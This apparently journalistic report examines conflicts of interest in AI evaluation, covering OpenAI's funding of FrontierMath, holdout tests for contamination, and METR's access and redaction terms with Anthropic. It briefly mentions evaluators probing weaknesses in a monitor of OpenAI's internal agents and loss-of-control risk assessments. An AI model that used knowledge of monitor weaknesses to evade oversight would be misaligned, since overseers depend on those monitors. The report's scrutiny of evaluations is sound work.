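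OpenAI's link to FrontierMath came out in January 2025, after a contractor for Epoch AI complained in an online post that the mathematicians had not known about it. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director and later a founder of Mechanize, apologised. In *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, Meyer (2025) reports his explanation that the contract had kept Epoch AI from disclosing the funding earlier. Besiroglu said the restriction also covered OpenAI's access to the data, and that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder.

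The contract can explain why Epoch AI did not name OpenAI to the mathematicians, but not why many of them did not know that any AI company was involved. They had signed agreements to keep the problems secret, and most of them believed that only Epoch AI would use their work, according to the contractor's post. Epoch AI had told some of them that an AI company was paying, without naming it, and later acknowledged that its contract had allowed it to tell all of them that much.

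Besiroglu said Epoch AI and OpenAI had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train its models on the problems and solutions. Because the agreement was not written down, outsiders cannot check its terms. It is unclear whether it covers other uses, such as testing trial versions of a model on the problems to see which design works best. A mathematician who did not want to speed up AI might object to that use as much as to training.

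Epoch AI promised to disclose such arrangements publicly and said it would tell future contributors about them before they take part. Its benchmark pages now carry a notice that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. Our World in Data, a website that publishes charts and the data behind them, repeats the notice with its FrontierMath figures.

### Four faults that critics run together

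*Thinking Machines* (2025), a review of how AI models do mathematics, describes the o3 result as somewhat controversial because OpenAI had financed FrontierMath and could see nearly all of it. Paying for a benchmark, seeing its answers, hiding the payment, and announcing a score that nobody else has checked are four separate faults.

OpenAI's sponsorship would have been a conflict of interest even if Epoch AI had disclosed it on the first day, because Epoch AI ranks OpenAI's models. A different funder would remove this conflict. Accepting the money wasn't misconduct, since hard problems are expensive to produce and Epoch AI had looked for other funders. The main danger is that a sponsor could influence what the benchmark measures, for example by asking for the kind of problem its models do well. Epoch AI mentions OpenAI's technical expertise but doesn't explain what OpenAI's staff contributed,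 so their influence is hard to judge.

The late disclosure harmed mathematicians who had to decide whether to contribute without knowing who would own their problems. Some might have refused if they had known. For six weeks, readers also assumed that no AI company was involved in FrontierMath. But the delay did not affect how many problems o3 solved, and earlier disclosure would not have made OpenAI's score more reliable.

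Unequal access to the data could affect the score. Training on the answers would be cheating, but a company can also gain in ways that its staff might consider normal. It can test each new version of a model on the problems and keep only the changes that raise the score. After enough rounds of this, a model may do better on FrontierMath than on equally hard problems that its developer has never seen. The company's competitors get a score only when Epoch AI tests one of their models.

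The score was also unverified, because OpenAI had run the test itself on a model the public could not yet use. OpenAI chose how much computing o3 received, what software surrounded it and which figure to announce. Meyer quotes Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies' claims, who called the presentation "manipulative and disgraceful" and said it made OpenAI look closer to human-level AI than it was. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI had reported its result accurately but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it without testing the model itself.

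A holdout set helps with both unequal access and unverified scores. Epoch AI withholds the solutions to some problems from OpenAI, then runs the model on all the problems itself, so the score doesn't depend on results reported by OpenAI. If the model does much better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has, some of its score probably comes from that access. If it does about equally well on both groups, access has not helped much. This comparison is fair only if the two groups are equally hard, so the holdout set should be chosen at random.

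Epoch AI's first defence relied on a holdout set that it had not finished. Besiroglu wrote in January 2025 as if the set already existed, and Glazer then pointed out that it did not, according to a timeline by the forum user bruce. Epoch AI planned a set of 50 problems, for which OpenAI would receive the statements but not the solutions. Withholding the solutions prevents a model from memorising Epoch AI's answers, but a company that has the statements can still work out the answers itself. Fifty problems is also a small sample. A model that can solve a quarter of such problems would score between about 13 and 37 per cent 19 times out of 20.

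### Epoch AI's own test of o3

Epoch AI published its results for o3 on 18 April 2025, the week OpenAI released the model. Dataconomy (2025) reports that the released o3 solved about 10 per cent of the problems, less than half the December figure. According to Crouse in *OpenAI’s o3*, two of OpenAI's cheaper models scored higher, with o4-mini first at 15 to 19 per cent and o3-mini second.

This does not show that the December figure was false. OpenAI had also published a lower score in December, which matches Epoch AI's result. BusinessGhana reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said during the announcement that o3 passed 25 per cent in "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that OpenAI had let the model do far more calculation on each problem than an ordinary user would pay for. A careful listener could have known this, but most of the public remembered only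 the higher number.

The model had also changed. Candid.Technology cites Wenda Zhou, of OpenAI's technical staff, as saying that OpenAI had adapted the released version to be cheaper, faster and more useful in everyday work. OpenAI has an interest in this explanation, but independent evidence supports it. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a benchmark of visual puzzles, found the released o3 significantly weaker than the December preview, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*.

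Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests more reasons for the gap. OpenAI may have used better supporting software or more computing, and its score may come from an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290. Epoch AI also limited computing much more tightly in April 2025 than it does today. That November, it raised the limit tenfold, to a million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes), because models increasingly ran out of tokens.

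OpenAI's smaller o3-mini had a similar gap. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* compares OpenAI's figure of 32 per cent with Epoch AI's 11 per cent. OpenAI's figure was for the model it was releasing, so a later change of model is a less likely explanation here, and differences in testing conditions probably mattered more. OpenAI also reported that o3-mini did almost as well on Tier 3 (28 per cent) as on the whole set, while Epoch AI found it much better at Tier 1 than at the harder tiers. Memorised answers could produce OpenAI's pattern, because a model can repeat the answer to a hard problem as easily as the answer to an easy one. Extra computing could also produce it, because it may help most on problems that need long reasoning.

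The December figure is still only OpenAI's measurement. Epoch AI tested a different model under different conditions, so it neither confirmed nor refuted that figure. But the April result is some evidence against cheating. OpenAI had the solutions to most of the 290 problems, so a model that had memorised them should have scored far above 10 per cent.

### Did OpenAI gain from its access?

Nat McAleese, then an OpenAI researcher, denied in January 2025 that the company had used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3 or its predecessor, o1. bruce quotes him as saying that OpenAI downloaded the problems long after it had fixed the training data, and looked at o3's results only after choosing the version to announce. These claims are specific enough that a single internal record could disprove them, which makes them more credible than a general denial. But outsiders can't see OpenAI's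 internal records, and McAleese was speaking only about o1 and o3.

For later models, the best evidence is how they do on the problems that Epoch AI withholds from OpenAI. OpenAI also commissioned Tier 4, but with stricter terms. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI has 28 of the 48 private problems with their solutions, and Epoch AI holds out both the statements and the solutions of the other 20. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight of the 48 in at least one of two runs, including five of the held-out problems. That is a quarter of the held-out problems and only about a tenth of those that OpenAI had, which is the opposite of what cheating would produce.

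Epoch AI made a larger comparison in 2026, when it tested GPT-5.4 Pro before its release. By then, OpenAI had the statements of all 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and the solutions to 237 of them, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

| Problems | GPT-5.4 Pro's score where OpenAI had the solutions | Its score on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
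| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

The two differences point in opposite directions, and Epoch AI reports that neither is statistically significant. This makes it very unlikely that the model had memorised the answers wholesale. But the held-out groups are too small to rule out a modest advantage. For Tiers 1 to 3, a rough 95 per cent interval runs from the model scoring 4 points higher on the held-out problems than on the others to scoring 25 points lower. An unfair gain of ten points would fit within that range and could easily decide which company leads.

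Epoch AI could sharpen the comparison by including other companies' models. Google and Anthropic don't have the solutions to either group of problems, so any gap in their models' scores would reflect a difference in difficulty. If their models also score ten points higher on the problems that OpenAI can see, those problems are easier. If only OpenAI's models show the gap, OpenAI's access is the likely cause.

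Testing on held-out problems can't reveal every use of the data. If OpenAI used FrontierMath to find out which training methods make a model better at mathematics, its models would improve on the held-out problems too, and the score would accurately measure their ability. The mathematicians who did not want to help an AI company build stronger models would still have reason to object.

Testing a model exposes the problems to its developer, because Epoch AI usually has to send them to the developer's servers. For data security, Epoch AI ran one model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on another firm's servers instead. It can do this when a developer lets others download the model, which OpenAI doesn't do with its leading models.

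Epoch AI has given other paying clients much less access. Google DeepMind commissioned a test of its "AI co-mathematician", a research tool built on its models. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes how Epoch AI's staff entered the Tier 4 problems and collected the answers themselves, while Google's developers saw neither the problems nor the tool's working. The tool solved 23 of the 48 problems. In 2025, xAI paid for an evaluation of Grok 4 and supplied computing credits, but did not require a secrecy agreement. Epoch AI published a Tier 4 score of 2 per cent. Network faults affected eight of the 48 problems and may have lowered that score, but Epoch AI still published a poor result for a paying client.

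### Errors in 42 per cent of the problems

On 11 May 2026 Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems, and that it believed most of the flags were valid. It released a corrected version a month later. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, published by Epoch AI, reports errors in 42 per cent of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338.

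Epoch AI had already fixed errors affecting two Tier 4 problems in January 2026. Its marking program had wrongly rejected some models' correct answers to one, and the statement of the other was faulty. Errors like these make models look weaker than they are. The June correction raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch AI's posts. Forecasts that used the old scores therefore started from too low a figure, whichever company's models they covered. Ordinary mistakes probably did more damage to those forecasts than OpenAI's access did.

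OpenAI probably paid for at least part of this correction, because Epoch AI's ledger lists the 2026 audit of FrontierMath's data as work for OpenAI. In March 2025, Coefficient Giving gave $70,000 to improve the benchmark.

OpenAI can reasonably pay to repair problems it owns. But it also benefits from higher scores, and an auditor who wanted to please OpenAI could remove problems that its models fail. The stable rankings are some reassurance, because selective removals would have moved OpenAI's models up the rankings. Readers would also benefit from knowing whether OpenAI's staff took part in the audit and whether they saw any held-out problems during it. Epoch AI's promise to disclose data access agreements would cover the second question.

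The errors could also be used to test for cheating. Where Epoch AI's stored answer was wrong, a model got credit if it had memorised that answer but not if it had solved the problem. Epoch AI could therefore check whether OpenAI's models gave these wrong answers more often than other companies' models. It has kept at least some of the models' old answers, since it re-marked several in January. Models might sometimes make the same mistake as the problem's author, but that should happen to every company's models. Even a few extra matches on long, unusual numbers would be hard to explain by chance, so this test could detect a leak too small to show up in the percentages.

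### The September 2026 scores

In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had scored 97.6 per cent on the corrected Tier 4. The announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 87.8 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The tier has 41 private problems left, so these scores correspond to 40 and 36 correct answers. OpenAI says it evaluated its own models either in its research environment or through its public interface, but does not specify which it used for FrontierMath. The announcement also quotes Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, which OpenAI pays for work on the benchmark, describing Astra as the "end of one era, start of another".

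OpenAI's access can explain little of this result. Epoch AI had held out 20 Tier 4 problems and removed seven from the tier in June, so at least 13 of the 41 should still be held out, unless the audit widened OpenAI's access. Astra missed only one problem, so it solved at least 12 of those 13. Claude Fable 5.1 also solved most of the tier, and Anthropic has no access to the solutions.

Scores are now too high for Tier 4 to separate the best models, but Epoch AI had already prepared a successor. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that nobody had solved as of August. An AI system must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Epoch AI therefore has no solutions to share with a sponsor. Each system must also work within a fixed budget, which avoids the main ambiguity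 in o3's December score. Sponsorship is harder to eliminate through benchmark design, and OpenAI has paid for the verifier of a related Epoch AI benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems.

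## Can an evaluator be independent if a company controls its access?

Epoch AI's trouble over FrontierMath began with funding from OpenAI. METR, the nonprofit behind the time-horizon measurements, avoids that problem by taking no payment from AI companies. But it still needs a company's cooperation to test a model before release and to learn how the company built and uses it.

Adan and colleagues distinguish authority over a test's design from authority over the infrastructure it needs. METR largely controls the design of its tests, since it chooses the tasks and scoring and draws its own conclusions. It has much less control over the infrastructure, because the leading American models run on servers that their developers control. METR can therefore test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees.

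METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen model evaluations from March 2023 to September 2026. METR did twelve of them in partnership with the developer. It did the other three without any company's involvement, and all three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, Chinese models that anyone can download and run. METR can test such models without permission, but only after release, when a warning may come too late.

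### What METR accepts and what it refuses

METR's money comes mainly from donors. It names foundations such as Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the Pew Charitable Trusts, and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. In August 2026 it announced commitments of about $71 million over six months, according to METR's *Updates*. Unlike Epoch AI, METR doesn't list how much each supporter gave, so outsiders can't work out how much it depends on any one of them.

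AI companies give METR free tokens, which they normally sell. A company that supplies tokens for a test of its own model is only covering a cost of the test. But METR also uses free tokens for its general research and engineering, which makes them a subsidy. In a 2025 fundraising appeal, METR said that several companies gave it continuing free access even when it wasn't evaluating anything for them. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the newsletter writer SE Gyges (2026) argues that an organisation that refuses cash but accepts tokens worth millions of dollars is not financially independent.

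METR calls the quantity of tokens significant but gives no dollar value, so it is hard to judge how strong this objection is. With $71 million in new commitments, METR could probably buy the tokens for its ordinary research and keep the free ones for tests. It couldn't buy access to an unreleased model, so it depends on companies more for access than for tokens.

METR has tightened its rule on gifts from people who work at AI companies. In the 2025 appeal, it was open to such gifts if no donor was senior enough to make major decisions and the gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR itself cited this policy as an example of its conflicting incentives. The limit was loose, because an evaluator that gets 40 per cent of its money from the staff of companies it tests depends on them almost as much as if the companies were paying, and many of those staff own shares in their employers.

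By 2026 METR had stopped accepting donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of leading AI companies. The ban, which METR repeats on its donation page, will probably cost it more each year, because many Anthropic employees plan to give away part of their new wealth. The ban's wording does not mention former employees or outside investors. It is also unclear how the ban applies when an employee gives to a pooled fund whose managers then choose METR. METR accepts money from pooled funds, including those of Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden.

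METR's conflict of interest policy allows for conflicts that remain whatever METR refuses. METR undertakes to reduce conflicts where it can and to disclose the rest in its assessments of companies. In one disclosure, quoted by SE Gyges, METR stated that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosts some of those employees. Readers can take disclosed ties into account, but a friendship is harder to describe in a report than a contract, and METR decides which ties are serious enough to report.

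### Should the company pay for its own test?

Apollo Research also tests AI companies' models, and it thinks the companies should pay. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluation should develop like larger, established industries, in which people are paid fairly for their work. Apollo therefore generally asks for a fair market fee until a better mechanism exists.

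Apollo Research has four rules that limit the resulting conflict. It doesn't accept fees that depend on the outcome, and it takes no grants or investments from an organisation it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Anyone with a financial interest in the organisation being evaluated stays out of the evaluation. It also turns down work that would misrepresent its findings.

Charging fees has advantages. When METR tests a model without charge, its donors pay for the work and the company gets a useful service for almost nothing. Few evaluators could raise $71 million from donors in six months, so a general ban on fees might leave only one or two organisations able to do the work. An evaluator can also disclose the exact amount of a fee, whereas the value of free access can only be guessed.

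Apollo Research's rules cover the current contract better than the next one. An evaluator might get 80 per cent of its income from four AI companies in equal shares. If it published a harsh report about one of them, it could collect its full fee as agreed and then lose the client, along with a fifth of its income. It might then have to dismiss staff. METR could lose access after a report like that, but no salaries would depend on the company's goodwill. A fee therefore gives the company a second way to punish the evaluator, in addition to withdrawing access.

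Recusal doesn't solve this either. An analyst who owns shares can hand the work to a colleague who doesn't, but everyone at the evaluator wants the contract renewed. A "fair market" price is also a doubtful safeguard when there are only a few buyers, all of whom might prefer a lenient evaluator.

METR argues for refusing fees partly on the grounds that independent funding has been crucial to pursuing the most promising research. One of its best-known studies found that experienced programmers overestimate how much AI tools help them. A company that sells such tools would have had little reason to commission the study.

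Neither METR's policy nor Apollo Research's gives the evaluator any right of access. METR has the better argument on incentives, but its policy suits an evaluator with generous donors, who have interests and opinions of their own. Apollo Research's policy is easier for a new evaluator to copy, and long contracts that the client can't end after a bad result could make it safer.

### Who decides what METR can publish

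Evaluators given access must keep companies' information confidential. In a note on how it protects such information, METR (2026) describes using codenames such as "playful-panda" for unreleased models, even between colleagues who know which model they mean. For each evaluation, METR makes a separate copy of its code that only the people working on that evaluation can open. Companies have good reason to want this secrecy, since a leak could help competitors or criminals. METR had two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key to publicly available models, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

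The same secrecy can protect a company's reputation. Readers usually can't tell whether a company removed a passage because it contained a trade secret or because it was embarrassing. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, METR staff member Lucas Sato listed what was missing from the published report: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. He said none of this affected METR's conclusions. Readers can't check this, but they at least know what kind of material they didn't see.

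Some of METR's older agreements required METR to get the company's approval before publishing. METR negotiated better terms for a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains the process. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their unedited reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication. It made minor edits in response to their comments, but no company had the right to approve or block the report.

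METR acknowledges that a company could leave the pilot without public notice at any time before it approved non-public information for the report. All four named companies stayed, but readers can't know whether a fifth joined, disliked what METR found and left. Even if no company left, each could have threatened to do so when discussing redactions.

Companies could also remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR noted only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it admits was subjective. Some details that supported its main claims were removed without a note.

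METR also left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that weren't particularly relevant to its main assessment. A careful editor would cut such claims anyway, but METR may have been less strict with flattering ones, and checking that would require the drafts. METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies. This may be the more serious omission for a government, which might want to know which company is furthest ahead and which is least careful.

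METR acknowledges that its need for good working relationships influenced the pilot's design and some of these decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. A commenter on METR's summary wrote that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

Other evidence suggests that METR can criticise a company and keep its access. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risks of automating AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey of how its staff used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because earlier METR research had shown that answers to such surveys tend to be badly calibrated. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than any other evaluator.

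This is good evidence that Anthropic tolerates public criticism of its reasoning, but weaker evidence about what would happen if METR threatened something worth billions of dollars, such as a new model's release. A company can benefit from a critic who finds faults in a report, because the criticism makes the critic's approval more valuable.

### The September 2026 dispute

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that each leading AI company host embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company with nearly as much access as an employee. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its models and training. Amodei committed Anthropic to doing this and named METR as an example of a suitable evaluator. He compared the idea to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks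 they oversee.

Two days later Kevin Bass (2026), who writes on Substack, claimed on X that METR was effectively on Anthropic's payroll. According to Bass, Dustin Moskovitz put Anthropic shares into the Good Ventures foundation, which funds METR and many organisations that warn about AI. Bass argued that if Anthropic failed, METR's funders would fail too, so METR could not harm Anthropic without endangering its own funding. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* reported that the post had nearly five million views, but said Protos had not evaluated whether it was true.

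Part of the claim is well supported. Moskovitz has confirmed the Anthropic shares and says that they are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, replied that the shares did not literally go to his organisation. That answer is narrow because Moskovitz is still the organisation's main funder.

The size of the stake is less certain. Bass put it at more than $7.7 billion and called it most of Good Ventures' portfolio. That matches the upper limit of a Forbes estimate, which, according to Protos, put the donated holding at up to 0.8 per cent of Anthropic. At the company's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, 0.8 per cent is worth $7.7 billion. Good Ventures' latest available tax filing reports $10.1 billion in assets but doesn't show the size of the stake, because it groups private investments together and doesn't name Anthropic.

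The link between Good Ventures and METR is the weakest. METR's list of supporters includes neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving, though METR says it has many supporters who aren't on the list. SE Gyges traces an indirect link through a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Coefficient Giving had funded the programme, which gave METR $10 million. He suspects that everyone involved expected the money to reach METR but says he can't prove it. The $10 million is about a seventh of the commitments METR announced in August. Epoch AI is far more exposed to this criticism than METR because it has a single dominant donor.

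METR also receives grants on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes from Jaan Tallinn, a large Anthropic shareholder. Without knowing the size of these grants, nobody outside METR can judge whether the connection matters.

Even if METR did depend on Good Ventures, the financial incentive that Bass describes would be small. Suppose Good Ventures does hold $7.7 billion of Anthropic shares, and a harsh METR report cut their value by 5 per cent. The foundation would lose $385 million. If it gave away 5 per cent of its assets each year, its annual giving would fall by about $19 million across all its causes, and METR's share of that cut would be negligible. An evaluator who wanted to please a donor would have more reason to worry about the donor's opinion of the report than about the share price.

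SE Gyges thinks personal ties are a more serious problem than money. He argues that financial auditing rules would disqualify anyone who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing, and that METR might have to decline the work under such rules. He also notes that several prominent METR employees previously held senior positions at Coefficient Giving, which Holden Karnofsky ran before he joined Anthropic.

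METR's published position answers only some of the criticism. METR refuses money from AI companies and their employees, which contradicts the claim that it is literally on Anthropic's payroll. METR and its critics agree on the facts about personal ties, since SE Gyges's best evidence is METR's own disclosure, but they disagree about whether disclosure is enough. Fields with few experts can't exclude everyone who knows someone in the industry, and METR recruits people who might otherwise work at AI companies. But it could keep a person with a close friend or partner at Anthropic off its Anthropic team. SE Gyges also suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review it publicly for conflicts of interest. The review would cost little compared with METR's income and would be more convincing than either side's assurances.

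He has two further objections that would apply even if METR had no ties to Anthropic. The first is about size. METR has told the press that it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. The second is that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes, which a bank can't do with its supervisor. This difference is central to the banking comparison. A supervisor's authority comes from the law and their salary from the state, so a bank that dislikes their findings still has to let them in.

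### Six METR employees inside Anthropic

A month of negotiation over who would control the results followed Amodei's proposal. *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story carried by NDTV, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic later became more open.

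On 14 October METR proposed terms for such work, under which developers would let evaluators interview staff in private and publish without long delays, and evaluators would be open about redactions and the limits of their access. Private interviews matter because an employee may not mention a problem while a manager is listening.

The next day Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work. Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. The METR employees cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

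Anthropic plans three levels of access, which differ most in the right to publish.

| Level | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, which reviews biological and chemical risks |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator may publicly challenge | None named so far |
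| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second level | METR |

Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face.

METR's right to challenge a redaction in public improves on the spring pilot, in which readers sometimes didn't know anything was missing. The company can still remove the material, but it now risks a public argument about why. SecureBio has no such protection. If it published nothing about a model, readers could not tell whether it had found nothing or Anthropic had refused permission.

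Anthropic says that evaluators need to be independent and should not hold shares in the company they evaluate, and it also treats financial and operational dependence as a problem. An embedded team can easily avoid holding shares, but it can hardly avoid some operational dependence while it uses the company's laptops, offices and tools. If METR still has about 35 employees, the six at Anthropic are roughly a sixth of its staff, and METR would need to find other work for them if Anthropic ended the arrangement. They also work alongside a possible future employer that can pay much more than a charity. A waiting period before they could join Anthropic would reduce that conflict.

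In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that the six researchers would spend most of their time keeping up with Anthropic's internal documents and could easily miss problems in the parts they never reach. He supports the arrangement as a pilot and wants the team to grow as the models become more capable. John Strand, who owns another security firm, calls it exactly the kind of oversight people have been asking for. The two views are compatible, since even a small team can find serious problems. But if it finds none, that is only weak evidence that a company of that size has none.

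OpenAI has promised a similar arrangement. Its work with METR in October was shorter. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents, and METR published a report on what they found. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March. A short, well-defined project like this leaves evaluators less dependent on the company than a permanent post would, but gives them less time to learn how the company works. In both cases the company still chose its evaluator.

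### What Anthropic removed from METR's November report

METR published its most detailed study of a single company on 5 November 2026, two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. The study examined how quickly Anthropic was improving its models and how much AI contributed. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the work began before Amodei's proposal and was separate from the embedded team.

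Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for just over eleven weeks, or roughly half a person-year. They interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay them but gave them free tokens, which they used mostly to analyse the data.

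METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main measurement used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On this index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4.

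The finding could have served Anthropic's interests, since investors like fast progress, but it was also awkward for a company whose chief executive had just called for the industry to slow down. METR's published range runs from almost no acceleration to a near tripling, and an evaluator trying to help sell shares would be unlikely to publish such a range.

Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR states that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. A table in the report lists the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

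Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces McCandlish's longer defence. He wrote that METR had complete independence to form its conclusions, and accepted that the redactions made its work harder for others to check. He argued that revealing what drives the acceleration would hurt Anthropic commercially and give its rivals a roadmap, which would increase the risks that concern METR.

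This reason is plausible, but it is also convenient for Anthropic because it would justify withholding almost anything important about how the company improves its models. Outsiders can't judge whether Anthropic applied it fairly. The redactions matter more because METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report disagreement within METR's team. Another analyst might have read the evidence differently, but nobody outside Anthropic and METR can see it. Anthropic could fix this without publishing its secrets by letting a second evaluator, chosen by someone else, see the unredacted evidence and report whether they agree with METR.

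The embedded team may be freer to publish its findings. For the November study, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* says the embedded team's reports are subject only to limited redactions in areas such as customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture. CNA's examples don't include information that might help a competitor, and it will be unclear whether Anthropic can still redact it until the team tries to publish something Anthropic would rather withhold.

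METR's access produced one result that no outsider could have reached. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. METR read the private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

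In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also disagreed with Anthropic about what the evidence meant for safety. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published this disagreement even though Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from that review too.

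## Do interests measurably change forecasts and test results?

METR has published findings that Anthropic might have preferred not to see, but the direct evidence on AI is a handful of cases, too few to show how often an interest changes a result. To measure that, researchers need many similar judgements from people with and without a stake in the answer, and ideally a record of who turned out to be right. Medicine, finance and transport planning have this kind of data, and in all three, people with a stake tend to make judgements that favour their interests.

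### Drug trials and their sponsors

An AI company that pays for a test of its own model is in much the same position as a drug company that pays for a trial of its own drug. In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, pooled 75 papers that compared manufacturer-funded trials of drugs and devices with trials funded by others. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

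Trials sponsored by manufacturers were 1.27 times as likely as independent trials to find that the product worked (95 per cent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 60 of every 100 independent trials found that a product worked, about 76 of every 100 sponsored trials would. Sponsored trials were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion, though the reviewers rated this evidence as low quality. The reviewers had too few papers to tell whether findings on side effects differed.

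Cochrane found no difference between sponsored and other trials in how they assigned patients to treatments or followed them up, and the sponsored trials were better at concealing who had received which treatment. But the sponsored trials' conclusions matched their own results less often. A reviewer who checked only these standard methods would have missed the bias, and the same could happen when an AI company runs a benchmark flawlessly.

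Medical Xpress (2017) reports the reviewers' list of ways a sponsor can influence a study, starting with how the question is framed. An AI company can likewise commission tests of the skills its model is best at. Even if every score is accurate, a reader may then overestimate the model.

A sponsor can also choose a favourable comparison. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* examined 192 trials that compared a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, with another drug. The conclusions favoured the drug being tested in 49 per cent of the trials and its competitor in 15 per cent. Nearly all the trials measured success indirectly, for example by a laboratory reading, rather than by whether patients stayed well. Benchmarks are indirect measures too, and an AI company can bias a comparison in its favour by giving its own model more computing power or better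 software than it gives a competitor's.

Only 20 of the 95 statin trials with declared industry funding included a description of the sponsor's role. In 19 of those, the sponsor had supplied the drug, analysed data or helped to write the paper.

Selective publication can mislead even when every published result is correct. If a company runs 20 trials of a useless drug, about one will probably look successful by chance at the usual standard of significance. Readers who see only that one will think the drug works. The last route is wording that turns a cautious result into a confident conclusion. This may be the main risk with AI forecasts, since few officials read past the summary.

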